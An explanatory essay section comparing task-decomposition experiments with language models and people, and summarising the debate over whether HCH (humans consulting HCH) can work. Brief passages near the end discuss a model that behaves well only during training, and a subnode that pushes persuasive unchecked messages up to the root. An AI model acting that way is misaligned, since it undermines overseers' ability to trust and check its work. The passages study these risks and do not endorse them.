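The base node's job differs across the six cases, and researchers ran the whole system with base models of different strengths in only four of them. The last two columns of the table below compare each system with the same model doing the whole task in one text, where that comparison exists.

| Case | Who chose the split | The model's jobs | Base models compared | Change from decomposition | Better than one pass? |
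|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book summaries (2021) | A program | Answering, combining | GPT-3 with 6 and 175 billion parameters | Unknown, since neither could read a whole book | Not tested in 2021; yes for two Llama 3.1 models in 2025 |
| Least-to-most prompting (2022) | The model, from worked examples | Splitting, answering, combining | Three GPT-3 models | SCAN: up 84, 76 and 61 points, strongest model first | Yes on SCAN, barely on word problems |
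| Isolated subquestions (2023) | The model | Splitting, answering, combining | One Anthropic model | Down 4 points | No, against chain of thought |
| Factored verification (2023) | The model | Splitting, checking | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | ChatGPT up 10 points, GPT-4 up 1 | Yes for ChatGPT, a tie for GPT-4 |
| Towers of Hanoi (2025) | People | Answering | Ten on single steps, GPT-4.1 mini on the whole puzzle | One run with no errors | Not tested; other models failed beyond about six disks |
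| Recursive language models (2025 and 2026) | The model, with instructions | Splitting, answering, combining | GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG-Pairs, depth 3: up 76 and 21 points | Yes on most long texts; no for Kimi K2 on shorter ones |

None of the six cases tests the threshold view directly, because researchers never kept adding labour to the weaker model to see whether it would catch up. The cases suggest four rough patterns, all with exceptions that mostly make sense once it is clear which job the model failed at.

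### The stronger model usually stays ahead

When the decomposition scheme was the same, the stronger base model nearly always did better. This held for the larger GPT-3 in the book tree, code-davinci-002 on SCAN and GPT-4 in factored verification. GPT-5 also beat Qwen3-Coder on all four long-text tests whenever the root could call other models.

When the root could only run code, Qwen3-Coder did better on two of the four tests. In Towers of Hanoi, gpt-oss-20B copied disks more reliably than Kimi K2, a model fifty times its size. In both exceptions the model had a narrow job, for which general ability matters less.

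Decomposition narrowed the stronger model's lead in factored verification but widened it in most other comparisons. The strongest model's lead over the weakest on SCAN grew from 16 points to 39, and the lead of Ou and Lapata's larger Llama also grew when it worked in a tree. A program combines the verdicts in factored verification, but in the other systems the model also combines the results, which gives a weaker model more chances to make mistakes.

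Even a strong model can answer every piece correctly and still combine the answers wrongly. On SCAN, code-davinci-002 made 13 errors with least-to-most prompting. In seven, according to Zhou and colleagues, it read "after" as "and". In the example they print, it translated both halves of the command correctly and then joined them in the wrong order. The other six errors involved "twice" or "thrice". In one, the model correctly worked out that "run around right" means four turns and four runs, but for three repetitions it wrote nine instead of twelve. More copies at the leaves would not have prevented either mistake.

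### A supplied split does not always favour the weaker model

Two of the cases fit the expectation that a weak model gains most when someone else has split the task. In Towers of Hanoi, a small model finished a puzzle whose solution stronger models could not write out in one text. In the book summaries in *BooookScore*, GPT-4's lead over Mixtral more than doubled once the model had to decide how to revise a running summary.

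When experts split the investor calculations in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, GPT-5 improved far more than GPT-4o. Even with worked examples of the correct split for last-letter lists, code-davinci-001 failed on almost every list of twelve words.

When the split is supplied, the models differ in how reliably they answer the pieces. Suppose a task has ten pieces, all of which must be right, and neither of two models can do it in one pass. A model that gets 98% of the pieces right will finish 82% of the tasks (0.98¹⁰), while one that gets 58% right will finish 0.4%, so the split helps the stronger model far more. But if the stronger model could already do the task in one pass, it has little to gain, and a weaker model that is reliable on single pieces gains most. The model that benefits most, whether weaker or stronger, is the one whose accuracy on the pieces is furthest above its accuracy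 on the whole task.

### Extra depth and the quality of the splitter

Only the work on recursive language models varied depth while keeping the base model fixed. GPT-5's gains on OOLONG-Pairs and Qwen3-Coder's losses on OOLONG support the idea that depth helps strong models and harms weak ones. In the same experiments, however, Qwen3-Coder gained from extra depth on BrowseComp-Plus, and GPT-5 lost 8 points on CodeQA between depths 2 and 3.

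Qwen3-Coder's losses probably come from syntax errors in the code it writes to split the task. By contrast, making a book tree deeper only adds nodes that merge summaries, so a model that merges well can handle more levels.

A better single-agent baseline also reduces the apparent benefit of depth. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5 inside OpenCode, a program that lets a model work on files, with the long text stored in a file. It scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, slightly above the best recursive result of 92.0, and 64.0 on CodeQA, where the recursive versions scored between 58 and 66. A model that can search a file can find a few relevant documents without a tree. The tree clearly helped only on OOLONG-Pairs, where OpenCode scored 4.8 and the deepest recursive version scored 76.0.

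### When one pass is already enough

Decomposition often hurts a model that can already do the task. Kimi K2 lost 27 points on OOLONG when it was run recursively, and strong fact-checkers did worse when the claims were split for them. On word problems that need only two steps, least-to-most prompting scored 74.5% and chain of thought 76.7%. A model that solves 95% of tasks alone can gain at most five points from decomposition, and each split or merge adds a chance of error.

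GPT-4 doesn't fit the pattern, since splitting the claims neither helped nor hurt it. Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't fit either. It judged incomplete answers better after Zhang split the reference answer into claims, because even a strong judge can miss omissions.

### Several agents against one

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues tried to measure how good a single model has to be before adding more models stops helping. Their agents were language models that acted in steps, used tools such as web search, and saw the results. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for 260 combinations.

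In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator hands out subtasks and checks the results, much as Hugh does in weak HCH. In a decentralized team, the agents debate one another, which is closer to strong HCH. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents. The table shows the average share of tasks solved.

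| Benchmark | One agent | Centralized team | Best of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (work of a junior analyst) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (centralized) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (decentralized) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% (decentralized) |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
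| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |

Teams did well in finance because one agent could read the news while others went through company filings or assessed the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent can craft a diorite wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the diorite, and crafting. The centralized team's mistake was to split this into separate subtasks for researching the recipe, checking the inventory, and crafting, even though the recipe takes one lookup and every agent can see the inventory.

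Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 results to find where extra agents stop helping. One term multiplies single-agent accuracy, P, by the logarithm of the number of agents. Its coefficient is −0.236, so extra agents help less when a single agent already does well. The coefficient for the number of agents alone is 0.040. The benefit of adding agents therefore disappears where 0.040 − 0.236P = 0, at P = 0.17. That is 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which they convert to an accuracy of about 45%.

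The 45% figure is much less certain than it sounds. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which puts the turning point anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The 260 results also come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. When Kim, Gu and colleagues allowed for this, they could no longer treat the −0.236 as a confirmed effect. The coefficient for single-agent accuracy on its own was still confirmed, but it is positive and only means that teams do better on tasks that a single agent also does well, though they take it as confirmation that teams stop helping strong agents.

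The best support for the 45% rule comes from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it held for 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairings. But each pairing used only 20 tasks, so the margin of error was about 20 percentage points. A model that got lucky working alone could score above 45%, and its teams would then probably look worse by comparison. This may account for some of the agreement with the rule.

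The averages in the table also show that single-agent accuracy alone doesn't determine how much a team helps. One agent solved about the same share of tasks in Finance Agent (34.9%) and Terminal-Bench (34.4%), but the best team raised accuracy by 28 points in Finance Agent and by less than one point in Terminal-Bench. Whether a task divides into parts that agents can work on separately seems to matter at least as much as how well one agent does.

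Stronger models did better in every kind of team, which fits the first pattern. The index of strength combined tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. It correlated only moderately (0.45) with the models' single-agent performance on these six benchmarks, so a general ranking is a rough guide to a model's base strength on a particular task.

Checking made a large difference to how well teams did. Independent teams, which had no checking, solved 37.0% of tasks overall, while centralized teams solved 46.3%. A single agent solved 46.6%, so on average the orchestrator's checks and guidance only made up for what splitting had lost. Although the teams and single agents had the same reasoning budget, a single agent had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as a centralized team. This implies that the team used about three times as many tokens in total, presumably because of the messages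 between agents.

### The same models on tasks that divide differently

Xu and colleagues show more clearly how much the task matters, because they ran the same models on six tasks of the same length. The table compares one pass over 128,000 tokens with the best result from splitting the text into chunks, with the same model reading the chunks and combining the notes.

| Task (score out of 1) | GPT-4o-mini, one pass | GPT-4o-mini, chunks | Llama 3.1 70B, one pass | Llama 3.1 70B, chunks |
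|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value stored under a key | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Find the number at a given rank | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summarize | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Name a masked character in a script | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The chunked scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of seven chunk sizes, picked after the scores were known. But in a separate test on two of the tasks, trying each size on five documents was usually enough to find one that did as well as the best, or nearly as well.

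Both models were far better at finding a number by rank when they read the list in chunks, and both beat the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 in one pass. But neither exceeded its own accuracy on short lists, which set the limit. Llama 70B scored 0.63 on a list of 1,000 tokens, 0.09 on one of 128,000, and 0.57 when it read the long list in chunks, so chunking recovered most of the accuracy lost to length.

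Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, scored only 0.23 on the shortest lists of numbers, so splitting longer lists into chunks could not have helped it much. On the lookup task, it scored 1.00 at 1,000 tokens and 0.01 at 128,000, so chunks could in principle restore nearly all of its accuracy. The model is therefore strong enough to be a leaf for the lookup task but too weak for the number task.

On the character task, Llama 70B's score rose from 0.04 with the smallest chunks to 0.17 with the largest, and was 0.18 when the model read the whole script in one pass. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens made no difference. The rise with chunk size supports Xu and colleagues' view that this task does not divide. But the models could hardly do the task even with the whole script, so a stronger model might have shown a larger loss from splitting.

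Xu and colleagues could not separately measure the three losses in their formula (from the task, the combiner and the workers), because that would require perfect notes on every chunk. They inferred which loss dominated from how the scores changed with chunk size. Their results also change how to read the fourth pattern. On the lookup task, GPT-4o scored 1.00 at every length, so it could not gain from chunking, while GPT-4o-mini fell to 0.60 and needed it. Whether one pass is enough depends on the length of the text as well as on the model.

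### Different models for splitting and answering

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-or-Conquer?*, used one model to split questions and another to answer them, then swapped the two. The stronger model was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the weaker was Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The splitter wrote up to three subquestions. The solver received these with the original question, answered them in order, and gave the final answer. The researchers tested on GSM8K, DROP and Bamboogle, which is a set of 125 questions by Press and colleagues that each require combining two facts.

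| Splits the question | Answers it | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | GPT-3.5 | 20.3 | 46.5 | 49.6 |
| Nobody | Vicuna | 9.4 | 26.7 | 33.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| Vicuna | Vicuna | 28.5 | 20.9 | 29.6 |
| Vicuna, trained on GPT-3.5's subquestions | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
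| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

Using the weaker model as the solver lowered scores by 37 points on GSM8K, 34 on DROP and 22 on Bamboogle. Using it as the splitter lowered them by 2, 9 and 6 points. When Vicuna was the solver, a better split barely helped on GSM8K and DROP. On DROP and Bamboogle, Vicuna did worse with GPT-3.5's subquestions than alone, which is evidence against the idea that a supplied split mainly benefits weak models.

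Much of the 45-point gain on GSM8K may come simply from writing out steps, because the single-pass baseline probably involved very little written working. GPT-3.5 scored 20.3% without subquestions, far below the 60.9% that code-davinci-002, an earlier model, had reached with chain of thought in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

Wu, Bai and colleagues also trained Vicuna to do each job by imitating GPT-3.5. As a splitter, the trained Vicuna was about as good as its teacher, at roughly a twelfth of the cost. As a solver, it improved a lot on GSM8K but got worse on DROP. They suggest that splitting mostly requires understanding the question, whereas answering requires knowledge. For example, a model can split "who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" by asking for both ages, but it has to know the ages to answer. In their view, splitting is hard to discover but easy to learn from examples, much as a physics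 theorem is easier to learn in class than to discover.

The untrained Vicuna did need the examples. Given a DROP question about how many field goals two football teams had kicked in the first half, it asked which teams were playing, what each had scored and who was ahead at the end. After training only on maths problems, it asked how many field goals each team had kicked in the first half. Zhou and colleagues had found that worked examples of splitting maths problems in a prompt did not carry over to questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, so training may teach the skill more broadly than a few examples can. But the field-goal question also involves counting, and the trained Vicuna had learned from a stronger model's choices.

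These results seem to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that models could solve nearly every failed GSM8K problem once a person had split it, but the two experiments cover different problems. Zhou and colleagues studied problems their method had failed to solve, while the table averages over the whole test, where most of the splits may be easy. The solver in *Divide-or-Conquer?* also had the original question, so it could ignore a bad subquestion and work the problem out itself. An isolated copy, such as a leaf in HCH or a sub-call in a recursive language model, cannot do this.

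Kim, Gu and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralized teams on BrowseComp-Plus and also found that the workers mattered more. For all three developers' models, strong workers under a weak orchestrator beat weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, a team of Claude Sonnet 4.5 workers directed by the weaker Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.42, compared with 0.32 for a team using only Sonnet 4.5. That result was an exception, as mixed centralized teams scored on average 12.6 points below teams using only the stronger model.

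The evidence from recursive language models suggests the opposite, but their root model does far more than write three subquestions. How much the splitter's strength matters therefore depends on how much work the system gives it and whether the workers can see enough of the task to correct a bad split.

### More tokens or a better model

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a system of this kind, the research feature of its assistant Claude, in which a lead agent directs subagents that search in parallel. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, a team of Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research tasks. Differences in token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance, and the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

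On this evidence, adding weaker models to a strong one can nearly double its results on research tasks. But most of the variation in results tracked the amount of work done, so the tree may have helped mainly by letting the models use more tokens in parallel. Testing this would require giving Opus 4 alone the same number of tokens. When Tran and Kiela fixed the thinking budget, splitting the work gave no advantage.

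## Language models as stand-ins for the human in HCH

In all six cases a language model did the work that HCH gives to a person. Ought had tried recursive decomposition with people before models were good enough to do this work. Its experiments between 2018 and 2020 were small and exploratory, but they are the closest thing to a test of HCH with human nodes, and they help distinguish the model results that would carry over to HCH from those that would not.

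### Ought's experiments with people

In the first experiment, programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that each need a mathematical idea and a working program. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed it to the next player with a shared document of notes and the code so far. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that 103 programmers volunteered between September and November 2018. They started 40 problems and solved four.

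The relay results don't prove much because the players had too little time. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) reports 281 turns, or about seven ten-minute turns per problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, so the relays could have finished most problems in those 70 minutes only if handing them over had taken almost no time.

Players struggled with the ten-minute limit. One remembered ten-page documents with no clear next step, some of which took the whole ten minutes to read. The same player made the most progress when someone had already marked out a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably in part because of one faulty line of code that nobody could find in ten minutes.

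A participant told John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who counts the relay as evidence against HCH, that the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating one another's work. Eventually one player, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the problem in a single turn. (Wentworth recalls turns of about five minutes, but they lasted ten.) If that account is right, some of the four successes were due more to one strong player than to the work done in earlier turns.

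Writing for Ought, Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone. Some players could not have solved the problems even with unlimited time, so a chain's failure does not show that splitting the work caused it. Unlike in HCH, the players worked in sequence and each saw the whole problem.

Mosaic, another of Ought's tools, came closer. It arranged questions in a tree and showed each participant one node, usually for 90 seconds. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions in late 2018, with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. All but one session used reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought concluded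 that limiting how much text each person could read and write would work better than limiting time, because rushing made the task harder than necessary. Overall, it wrote that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

In 2019 Ought switched from dividing up the task itself to dividing up the job of judging the answers. Its *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who must say what a music critic thought of an album but can read at most 650 characters, about a hundred words. According to *Progress update October 2019*, a summary of the project, two experts have read the whole review, and one of them is trying to trick the judge. The judge may ask the experts up to six questions. Each question goes to a new judge, who uses the same process to decide which expert answered it honestly. The chain stops when a judge can decide without asking another question.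 The experts can say anything, but they cannot falsify quotations.

### Judging one step of an argument

The fullest results come from a simpler version of this experiment, which Ought (2020) reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert supported the claim as well as possible with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, without the review, and estimated how likely that step's claim was to be true. At least four people judged each step. The system accepted the original claim only if every step passed.

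Ought compared arguments of three depths. At depth 0 the judges saw only the claim, at depth 1 the claim with quotations, and at depth 2 the claim with supporting subclaims, each with its own quotations.

| Argument | Verdicts that were right | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 28 of 51 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Depth 1 | 33 of 51 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Depth 2 | 34 of 49 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

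Seeing some evidence helped the judges, but the second level added almost nothing. Even these figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the passing mark for each depth after seeing the data. With other settings, accuracy at depth 2 fell as low as 55%. The judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they mostly tended to believe what they read. Some judges at depth 2 could also read up to 600 characters, while those at depth 1 could read 400. Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment wrote the claims, and chose ones that suited a two-level argument.

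The human judges' mistakes resemble those of the models. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seems to support the claim, but the reviewer meant immature adults. Other details in the review made that clear, but no short quotation could include them. For much the same reason, GPT-3 mistook a request for a dance in *Pride and Prejudice* for a marriage proposal. Ought also examined the nine false claims that judges accepted at one intermediate setting. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. The newer models that Zhang tested as judges also missed omissions when they checked an answer claim by claim.

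So isolation caused losses even when people filled the nodes. Ought thought the results would improve with larger trees, clearer tasks, and rebuttals that could make their own claims instead of only quoting the review, but it had not tested any of these changes.

### What changes when a person takes the model's place

The most obvious difference between human and model nodes is how much text they can take in. At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 15,000 words in an hour, while the Llama models that Ou and Lapata tested could read most of a long novel in one pass. A tree of Hughs would have to split that novel, so splitting can help a person more than it helps a recent model. When a model does as well in one pass as in a tree, this is therefore weak evidence against HCH. But the difference also counts against HCH. Human leaves would be smaller, so the tree would need more levels of combining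 and could lose information at each.

Some of the gains from splitting tasks come from a weakness that people don't share. Llama 3.1 70B looked up a value in a long list correctly 15% of the time when it read the list in one pass, and every time when the list was split into chunks. A person with a search function would find the value at once, so this gain isn't evidence that splitting would help Hugh.

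Models also make mistakes on steps that an attentive adult would get right. One read out a row of letters correctly and then joined them wrongly, and another returned a line of Python instead of its answer. Such mistakes compound over a long task, so in this respect the model trees make HCH look worse than it would be. How much worse is uncertain, because people make mistakes too. One faulty line of code survived to the end of the 41-player relay, and people are more error-prone when hurried, as a copy of Hugh with little time would always be.

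Identical copies share their blind spots whether they are people or models, so in this respect a language model is a better stand-in for Hugh than Ought's mixed groups were. But a language model chooses its words partly at random, so two runs can make different mistakes. MAKER, the system that solved the million-step puzzle, relied on that variety. Christiano defined the machine in HCH as giving exactly the answer Hugh would give, so asking it the same question twice gets the same answer. Hugh could reword the question or ask one copy to argue the opposite case. Unless this makes the copies err differently, voting would help HCH less than it helped MAKER. One commenter on Wentworth's argument suggested avoiding this problem by putting a small team of different people at each node.

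The models also had relevant knowledge before they started. GPT-3 had probably read some of the famous books it summarized, GPT-5 found the festival named after a stew because it could guess the dish, and GPT-4.1 mini has surely seen many examples of long multiplication split into steps. Hugh is educated, but no person has read as widely as a language model, so on an unfamiliar subject he would do worse than these results imply.

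Stronger models usually know more as well as reason better, and comparing base models can't easily separate the two. Part of the lead that stronger models kept in the cases may therefore come from knowing more facts. That would favour Christiano, because the threshold view allows for missing facts, which a copy can look up.

People should be better than models at noticing when they are confused. When DeepSeek v3.2 received a question about "magic numbers" without the passage it referred to, it answered from nuclear physics. Most people would have asked which numbers were meant. A tree of models therefore passes confident nonsense up to higher nodes, where a tree of Hughs might have stopped it. But Ought's human judges could give a low estimate whenever the evidence fell short, and they often didn't, so we shouldn't count on this advantage too much.

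HCH also removes one of the ways people catch confusion. A commenter in another discussion of factored cognition compared understanding to sitting in a meeting, where you listen and speak up when someone proposes something you tried last week. A node in a tree stops after it returns its report, so it never sees the later remark that would have reminded it of something relevant. This is true whether the node is a person or a model.

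The last difference is time to learn. A person can study an unfamiliar subject for years, which is a large part of what makes people capable, but a copy of Hugh cannot. Ought imagines someone working alone with a computer for 15 minutes. They can look things up and weigh considerations, but they probably can't describe a field theory "in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken", because 15 minutes is too short to learn the physics. Ought then gives this person 100 assistants, who are copies of them with 15 minutes each. It expects the group to do a lot more than the person could alone, and leaves open which tasks would stay out of reach. If each assistant has 100 assistants in turn, the tree holds about 2,500 hours of thinking, more than a year of full-time work, but no one in it has studied physics for more than 15 minutes.

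Language models are in a similar position, since using a model does not normally change what it has learned, and a new copy remembers nothing from earlier use. But they have already been trained on physics, law and programming. Their results therefore overstate how well HCH would do on problems that need a subject Hugh has not studied, which include most of the advanced problems people hope to solve with HCH. This is probably the most serious of the six differences, because it affects what the tree can understand at all, while the others affect how often it makes mistakes.

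### Whether many limited thinkers add up to a better one

Christiano holds that a reasoner above some threshold can make up for lesser ability with more labour, even if each round of amplification gains only a little. The dispute is about whether amplification produces even that small gain on hard problems, and whether the gains keep adding up.

Wentworth answers that people have already tested this. He made the argument in a 2022 post that he called a rant, warning that it gave his unkind intuitions and not his considered view. He calls HCH the infinite bureaucracy. Real bureaucracies, he argues, mostly consist of decent people trying to help, and they fail because coordination is scarce and it is hard to draw lines between people's jobs. Anyone who has worked in a company with more than a dozen people knows this, and the relay players found the same.

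Wentworth gives examples of knowledge divided between two people. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract, and her lawyer knows the law. Both are honest and have every reason to cooperate, yet Wentworth expects that a business owner who is herself an expert in contracts would write a better one than the two of them together. His other examples are a designer and a programmer, and a borrower and an honest mortgage adviser. People have had strong economic reasons to solve this problem for centuries, and he thinks they have no good general solution. He adds that factoring has to work for the large majority of real problems to be useful for aligning AI, so a steady supply of problems that people split badly would be enough to make it fail.

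Engineers in the discussion backed him up. One had worked on many teams that designed complex devices, and agreed that ten people can build a better device than any of them could alone. But they do it by constantly explaining things to one another, until their understanding largely overlaps. If they were replaced with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time, the project would collapse. A fault in a laser may be easiest to fix by changing an algorithm, so someone has to know about both.

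In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky doubts the proposal's safety as well as its capability. He accepts that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person, but does not accept that the same holds for a vast assembly of short-lived copies. The assembly's capability conflicts with its safety. If it solves a problem that no copy can understand in a day, the understanding must be in the messages between copies. No copy can then vouch for the result, and the good intentions of each copy don't guarantee what the whole assembly will do.

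The best-known reply to Wentworth came from Wei Dai, who objected that Wentworth relied too much on intuitions about existing human institutions. Dai pointed out that economists attribute the waste in firms and markets to people's differing interests, whereas copies of one person share their interests, and in HCH their labour is free. He asked why the usual failures would remain if the copies agreed on the goal and any number of them could work on coordination. Dai described himself as fairly sceptical of HCH, for this and other reasons, but thought Wentworth had not made the case.

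Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He thinks the hard part is finding out who has contributed what and what each option costs, and shared goals don't supply that information. Another commenter said that during the pandemic, the members of his shared house trusted one another completely but still spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection, until they put a price on risk and let each person decide.

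Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, named further differences between HCH and an office. A tree can be far larger than any human organisation. If each node asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate 2¹⁰⁰ nodes. This did not persuade Wentworth, because organisations seem to get worse as they grow. He did accept Shah's point that teaching a way of working to a thousand employees takes a thousand times the effort of teaching it to one, while copies need to learn it only once and so could use a far more elaborate system. Wentworth thought that if so much depends on this, researchers ought to be testing it on people.

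The relay surprised neither Shah nor Wentworth. Before anyone had played, Shah considered a puzzle about cubes that one person might solve in five hours. He guessed that a relay would be more than 50 times slower, which comes to about 1,500 turns, and that in practice it would never finish. For an easier problem, he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the notes and find the answer alone. Since Shah and Wentworth expected the same result and still disagreed about HCH, the relay cannot settle their disagreement.

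Others think experiments with today's nodes are weak evidence for or against HCH. One defender of amplification said it might succeed even if no small group of people ever solved a hard textbook exercise without having read the book, because a real system would have many more nodes, as well as stored strategies and automated task splitting. Another commenter noted that in iterated amplification the model near the top has trained on the output of earlier trees and should be far more capable than the person or model at the start. By that argument, Qwen3-Coder's failure at depth 2 shows only that it was a poor starting model.

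The warning about scale is fair, since none of the recursive systems went deeper than three levels or had more than a tiny fraction of the labour that Christiano has in mind. But the argument would discount every feasible experiment on HCH. It is also too sweeping, because some of the failures do not depend on whether the node is a person or a model. A leaf that never received the rest of the chapter lacks the information in it, however many other leaves there are, and Ought's judges and GPT-3 both had this problem.

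Each side can cite some of the cases. The strongest for Christiano are the book summaries in which many calls to an 8-billion-parameter Llama beat one call to a model nearly nine times its size, and the million-step puzzle, where a small model and a voting rule compensated for thousands of expected errors. But the weaker model did not have to find the plan in either case.

Wentworth and Yudkowsky can cite Qwen3-Coder's scores on OOLONG-Pairs, which stayed flat as depth increased while GPT-5's rose with each level. They can also cite GPT-5.2's results on maths problems, where the recursive system did well only when people supplied the plan. The Minecraft crafting tasks closely fit Wentworth's picture, since a team that divided a three-step job did half as well as one agent. The training of RLM-27B is relevant to the one point on which Wentworth and Shah agreed. Telling the model to hand tasks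 to a fresh copy lowered its score, but training it to do so raised it. Copies can therefore learn a shared way of working, at least when each is already reliable on a single task.

### A more able Hugh

Suppose the person in HCH were cleverer, better educated or more careful. Some of these improvements would let the tree solve problems it otherwise couldn't, and others would only let it finish sooner.

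Making Hugh more careful mostly reduces the work needed. By MAKER's voting formula, a Hugh who is right 99% of the time needs less than half as many votes to get through a million steps as one who is right 90% of the time. This holds only if the less careful Hugh's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. If he gets a step wrong every time, extra copies don't help, but a more able Hugh makes harder tasks possible. In Checkers Jumping, o4-mini came close to this kind of repeated error when it dropped red pieces from its board.

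Similarly, some knowledge, such as the boiling point of ethanol, only saves Hugh from asking a copy to look it up. But he cannot write his command of French, or his feel for which proofs are likely to work, into a message, and a copy without these skills cannot look them up. For skills of that sort, a better base node probably does raise the ceiling. Vicuna-13B did worse on the reading test DROP with GPT-3.5's subquestions than alone, which shows that even a better splitter could not supply what the answering node lacked.

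Whether the difficulty of finding a good split limits what HCH can do depends on whether Hugh can recognise one. If he can, a thousand copies can each propose a split and another copy can pick the best, so a cleverer Hugh who thinks of it at once only saves a thousand turns. If he can't, the good proposal is lost among the others. On maths problems, GPT-5.2's root node could have sent out the right subquestions but continued with a method that scored close to zero, so recognising a bad approach may be harder than carrying out a good one. Nobody has measured these two skills separately in people.

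The most likely limit seems to be how much Hugh can take in during one sitting. When the parts of a problem depend on one another, as in a novel whose theme builds up from small hints or an engineering design with many trade-offs, one node must hold enough of them in mind at once. If Hugh can grasp calculus in a day, the tree can use calculus. It is unclear whether a tree with a slower Hugh could do so through notes and handovers, and the relay, in which players spent their whole turns reading, is not encouraging. Giving each copy a month instead of a day might help as much as making Hugh cleverer. But human examples of a month's thinking are much scarcer than examples of an hour's, and iterated amplification needs many examples to train on.

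### Accuracy and trust

Nearly every number in the six cases measures how often a system was right. Christiano, however, proposed HCH as a standard of judgment that people could trust because it contains nothing but one person's thinking. A commenter on the relay write-up separated the question of whether a system made of well-meaning parts stays well-meaning as it grows from the question of whether it can compete with systems trained in other ways. On this reading, factored cognition is a hypothesis about the second question, and most of the results with models are evidence about that question too.

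A system that loses some accuracy by splitting tasks can therefore still be worth having if people can check its steps. In *AMA Ought*, an August 2022 question-and-answer session, Ought's staff explained why this matters for safety. If developers train one large model only on ratings of its final answers, they cannot tell from those ratings whether it has good intentions or behaves well only during training. Ought proposed building the system from smaller models that are not trained jointly on the final result, so that people can check what each one does. It did not expect to avoid training on results altogether, but thought that reducing it would still help.

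Of the six cases, only the work of Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured something close to trust. Having the model answer subquestions in isolation slightly lowered its accuracy but cut the damage from a misleading suggestion by more than half.

Wentworth thinks a large tree would not be trustworthy even if all its nodes were honest and well-meaning. In his scenario, a copy far down the tree ignores its task and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know some striking thing. If the argument is catchy, the next copy passes it up, whether or not it is correct. If one node in 10,000 produced such a message, a tree of a million nodes would contain about 100 of them, and the most persuasive would have the best chance of reaching the root. Another commenter asked whether regular experiments would keep such a tree trustworthy, and Wentworth agreed that they would make him much more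 hopeful. He also thought that a society of copies of himself would watch for the problem, but doubted that most people's copies would.

A more able Hugh might resist these messages better, but he would also write more persuasive ones, since the same person is at every node. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. With language models, replacing a weak base model with a strong one may improve accuracy but remove some of the reason for building the tree. Ought preferred small models partly because a model with less computation and memory has less capacity for hidden knowledge.
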